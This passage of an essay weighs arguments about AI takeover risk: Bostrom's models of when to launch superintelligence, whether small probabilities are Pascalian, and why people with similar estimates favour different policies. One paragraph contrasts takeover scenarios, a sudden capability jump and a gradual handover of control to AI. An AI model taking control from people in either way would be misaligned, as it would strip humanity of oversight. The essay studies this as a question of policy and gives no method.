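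In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, they have 1,400, because they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately, with a probability *x* that it kills everyone, raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%.

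A person could reasonably refuse a 97% chance of dying next week even if the other 3% brought 1,400 years. Bostrom's later models partly account for this preference by giving less weight to distant years, and they also let the danger fall while researchers work on safety. In these models, it is usually best to launch as soon as possible if the initial risk is low, while higher risks typically justify waiting a few years. He counts only people alive today, so the loss of all future generations has no weight. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly in favour of rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

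The probability a sceptic assigns to takeover affects how much delay she should accept. About 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year. Suppose a one-year pause would remove a tenth of the risk of takeover. If the risk is 5%, the pause saves 40 million expected lives, so it is worthwhile unless superintelligence would have prevented about two-thirds of that year's deaths. If the risk is 0.1%, the pause saves 800,000 expected lives, and it is not worthwhile if superintelligence would have prevented more than about 1.3% of the deaths.

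But a sceptic can't always use this argument. If she gives takeover 0.1% because she expects AI to remain weak, she can't also claim that a pause would lead to millions of deaths by delaying cures that only a very powerful AI could find. The argument is a good one for someone who expects superintelligence and thinks people will stay in control of it.

Strong action could also concentrate power. A government might put all advanced AI development into one closely guarded project. That would make safety rules easier to enforce, but it would also make it easier for a few people to seize control. If this lowered the risk of AI takeover from 5% to 4% but raised the risk of a permanent human dictatorship from 1% to 3%, the overall danger would grow. Halting AI has another drawback if AI would have protected people from other disasters. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs AI against such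 dangers, and its author was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent.

### Is this Pascal's wager?

Sceptics who feel forced to accept the result of the multiplication often compare it to Pascal's wager. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if they doubt that he exists. Believers give up some time for worship in return for a chance of eternal happiness, and an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss, however unlikely the reward is.

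In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, Ozy Brennan gives two objections to Pascal. Many religions promise eternal rewards and punishments, and there could even be a god who punishes believers, so the infinite stakes don't favour any one faith. People are also bad at reasoning about infinities and extremely small probabilities.

Yudkowsky invented a version without infinities in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill unimaginably more people than there are atoms in the known universe. The victim thinks he is almost certainly lying. But the stranger can always name a number big enough to outweigh her doubt, so by a strict calculation of expected value she should pay. Yudkowsky had no satisfactory solution, but said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than hand over the money.

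The comparison with AI fails at 5%, because the advocate gets 400 million by multiplying an ordinary probability by the number of people already alive, without any infinite or astronomical number. Brennan guesses that the chance of human extinction by AI in the next decade is about 1%, and notes that people reason about such chances all the time. For example, roughly 1% of Americans are in prison.

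The charge of Pascal's mugging also fails at a probability of 0.1%. Gregory Lewis (2023), in *Most\*, small probabilities aren't pascalian*, points out that pilots practise for engine failures, although these cause a fatal crash in at most about one flight in a million. People consider this prudent. Lewis concludes that a risk of one in a million or more can't be dismissed as Pascalian, though it may still be too small to justify a particular expense. A risk of 0.1% is a thousand times higher than one in a million.

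The comparison with Pascal's mugging begins to fit if the probability of takeover is one in a billion. The expected number of deaths among eight billion people is then eight, and a policy that removed a tenth of the risk would save less than one life on average. An advocate who still wanted drastic action would have to count vast numbers of future people. He could then add more whenever the sceptic lowered her estimate, just as the mugger raises the reward he promises.

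Appeals to future people can cause the same trouble when the risk is 5%. Shulman and Thornley warn that treating the loss of all future generations as overwhelmingly bad would require governments to accept extreme hardship today for a minuscule reduction in risk, such as by cutting pensions and medical care to build underground colonies. Voters would reject this, so Shulman and Thornley base their case on what citizens would pay to protect themselves.

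A cut-off between sensible probabilities and Pascalian ones would depend on the period chosen, just as a 5% minimum does. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* notes that a risk of 1 in 100 per century is also a risk of 1 in 5.2 billion per minute. Lewis gives the example of looking both ways before crossing a road. The benefit is tiny each time, but a person who never looked would run a much larger risk over her lifetime.

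### The chance of making a difference

Brennan and Lewis mostly discuss how likely the disaster is, but the Pascal's mugging objection depends on how likely it is that paying would help. Elliott Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or to hell. A stranger offers to rig the coin so that everyone goes to heaven, in exchange for your wallet. The risk of hell is 50%, but giving him the wallet is still foolish, because he almost certainly can't do what he promises.

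To answer the charge, an advocate therefore has to show that people can reduce the risk, not just that it is 5%. Thornley thinks they can, because the situation is still unsettled and most people are only a few acquaintances away from someone who influences governments or AI companies.

One commenter under his post replied that the argument is usually about what society should do, and nobody doubts that the US government could affect the risk. Another argued that many tiny contributions can add up to a large one. If 10,000 researchers together cut the risk from 5% to 4.5%, each accounts for a reduction of 1 in 2 million. That looks Pascalian by Lewis's threshold, but it amounts to 4,000 expected lives saved per researcher. If every researcher dismissed her own share as too small to matter, all 40 million expected lives would be lost.

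Narayanan and Kapoor have a different worry about Pascalian reasoning. They say that with billions of lives at stake, the expected harm from even a 1% risk is so great that it would imply drastic policies, such as multiplying safety spending many times over or stopping AI development. They think no method supports the 1% estimate, so they consider it extremely unwise to base such decisions on it.

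But they accept too much of the advocate's reasoning. A 1% risk would justify a ban only if the ban reduced the risk enough to outweigh its downsides. A sceptic can therefore grant the 1% and still oppose the ban, without proving that nobody can estimate the risk.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI agrees that advocates shouldn't rely on tiny probabilities. He thinks disaster is very likely, but says that if it were very unlikely, AI shouldn't get major attention, because other dangers would deserve it more. He objects to researchers who give middling probabilities and then act as though the danger were negligible. In an example he borrows from Yudkowsky, a cautious accountant planning for a toll bridge assumes that half as many people will use it as expected, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times as many, most of them in heavy lorries. Researchers who make modest predictions about AI are being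 cautious in the accountant's way, but the people who decide whether to release it should think like the engineer.

That is a good reason not to ignore a probability of 5%. It doesn't show which precautions to take, and people who give low numbers disagree about that more than one would expect from their numbers.

### Similar numbers, different policies

| Person | Estimate | What should happen |
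|---|---|---|
| Brennan | about 1% for extinction within ten years | strict regulation, and a ban on deploying advanced AI unless someone has verified that it is aligned |
| Adelstein | 2.6% for misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone | far more alignment research, because the situation is dire |
| Hanania | 12% for extinction, and 4% that it is also preventable | technical work, but no government control of the industry |
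| MacAskill | 1–10% for existential risk from AI | many technical and political measures at once |

These estimates cover different events and periods, so ranking them is not very informative. Still, Brennan estimates about 1% and wants strict laws, while Hanania estimates 12% and wants none.

Adelstein compares the world's position to riding in a car driven by a ten-year-old. In a comment under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill recommends an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach, in which people pursue many measures that each help a little. He thinks this is right for any credence between 1% and 40%, so even a large change in his own wouldn't alter his general strategy.

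The four differ partly over which measures would work. Adelstein thinks better alignment methods would probably succeed if ordinary training failed, so he considers more research valuable. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that researchers can solve the problem in time, and conclude that only a worldwide ban would help. MacAskill thinks many easy improvements are still available. One reader objected that such improvements aren't real wins because they wouldn't bring the risk below 50%. But a measure can be worthwhile without making the world safe, since cutting the risk from 60% to 55% would save as many expected lives as eliminating a 5% risk.

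They also disagree about the harm that restricting AI could do. Hanania expects AI to be hugely beneficial if it doesn't destroy humanity, and fears that frightened politicians will hold it back indefinitely, as he thinks they did with nuclear power. He adds that a less intelligent civilisation might fall to a pandemic or a nuclear war. MacAskill worries that concentrating AI development would make it easier for people to seize power. He leans towards thinking that slightly faster progress is good for now, partly because it would alert society sooner, but he wants governments to be able to slow AI down later.

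Brennan and Hanania also differ in their values. Brennan holds that uncertainty about whether a technology will drive humanity extinct is enough to justify heavy regulation. Hanania puts the burden of proof on those who want to interfere. More evidence about AI wouldn't settle this, because they could agree on the exact probability and still disagree about who should have to prove what before a company may proceed.

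Two people who assign the same probability to takeover and agree on costs and values can still want different laws if they imagine different kinds of takeover. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that slightly different stories lead to substantially different research and policy agendas. If the danger is that one system suddenly becomes far more capable than people, governments might need to control AI chips before that happens. If the danger is that people gradually hand control to AI, rules about which decisions AI may make could help more.

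### Conceding a number without conceding the argument

A sceptic who thinks the probability of AI takeover is 2% may hesitate to say so, because she expects the advocate to announce that even sceptics admit the danger and should support his treaty. She can protect herself by saying 0.1% or "negligible" instead. Hanania admits that his own doubts about AI risk may be motivated reasoning, since he finds the idea of giving up his usual subjects to work on a narrow technical issue extremely unappealing.

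Lowering the number to avoid a policy can lead her to reject policies she should support. In Jones's main case, a risk of 2% justifies spending 23% of GDP a year, while a risk of 0.1% justifies spending nothing. Her false 0.1% would give her a reason to reject the treaty, but it would also count against research and testing that she might have found worthwhile at 2%. And because she chose the number for its consequences, new evidence won't correct it.

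Advocates can be just as careless about the number. Suppose a sceptic persuades an advocate that the risk is 0.5% instead of 5%, and he replies that this is still 40 million expected deaths. She then persuades him that it is 0.05%, and he says that 4 million is still a terrible toll. If he wants the same treaty each time, his argument doesn't depend on the probability. She could save time by asking at the start how low it would have to be for him to change his mind about the treaty.

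Vague words are no safer, because they can stand for very different probabilities. MacAskill called the risk of AI takeover "enormously important", which, according to a reply to him, might be a polite way of describing a chance of 1 in 10,000. A number can be hard to interpret too. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

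Advocates can also lose an ally when people assume that believing in the danger means supporting one particular remedy. MacAskill once tried to persuade someone to start funding AI safety who could have doubled the philanthropic money for it. This person took AI takeover very seriously, but the conversation failed because they thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, which they considered stupid.

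The sceptic can avoid much of this by settling on her credence before anyone mentions a policy, for example with the urn of red and white balls. She can then judge each proposal separately. She might give takeover 5% and support independent testing because it is cheap and could reveal dangerous abilities in time. She might also oppose a worldwide ban because she thinks it would give a few governments too much power and that some countries would secretly ignore it. These positions are consistent, though the advocate can still dispute her view of enforcement.

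It would be much harder for a sceptic to grant 5% and oppose everything, even a research programme as cheap as the one Shulman and Thornley propose. To reject that programme, she would have to think the research is almost useless or likely to make the danger worse.
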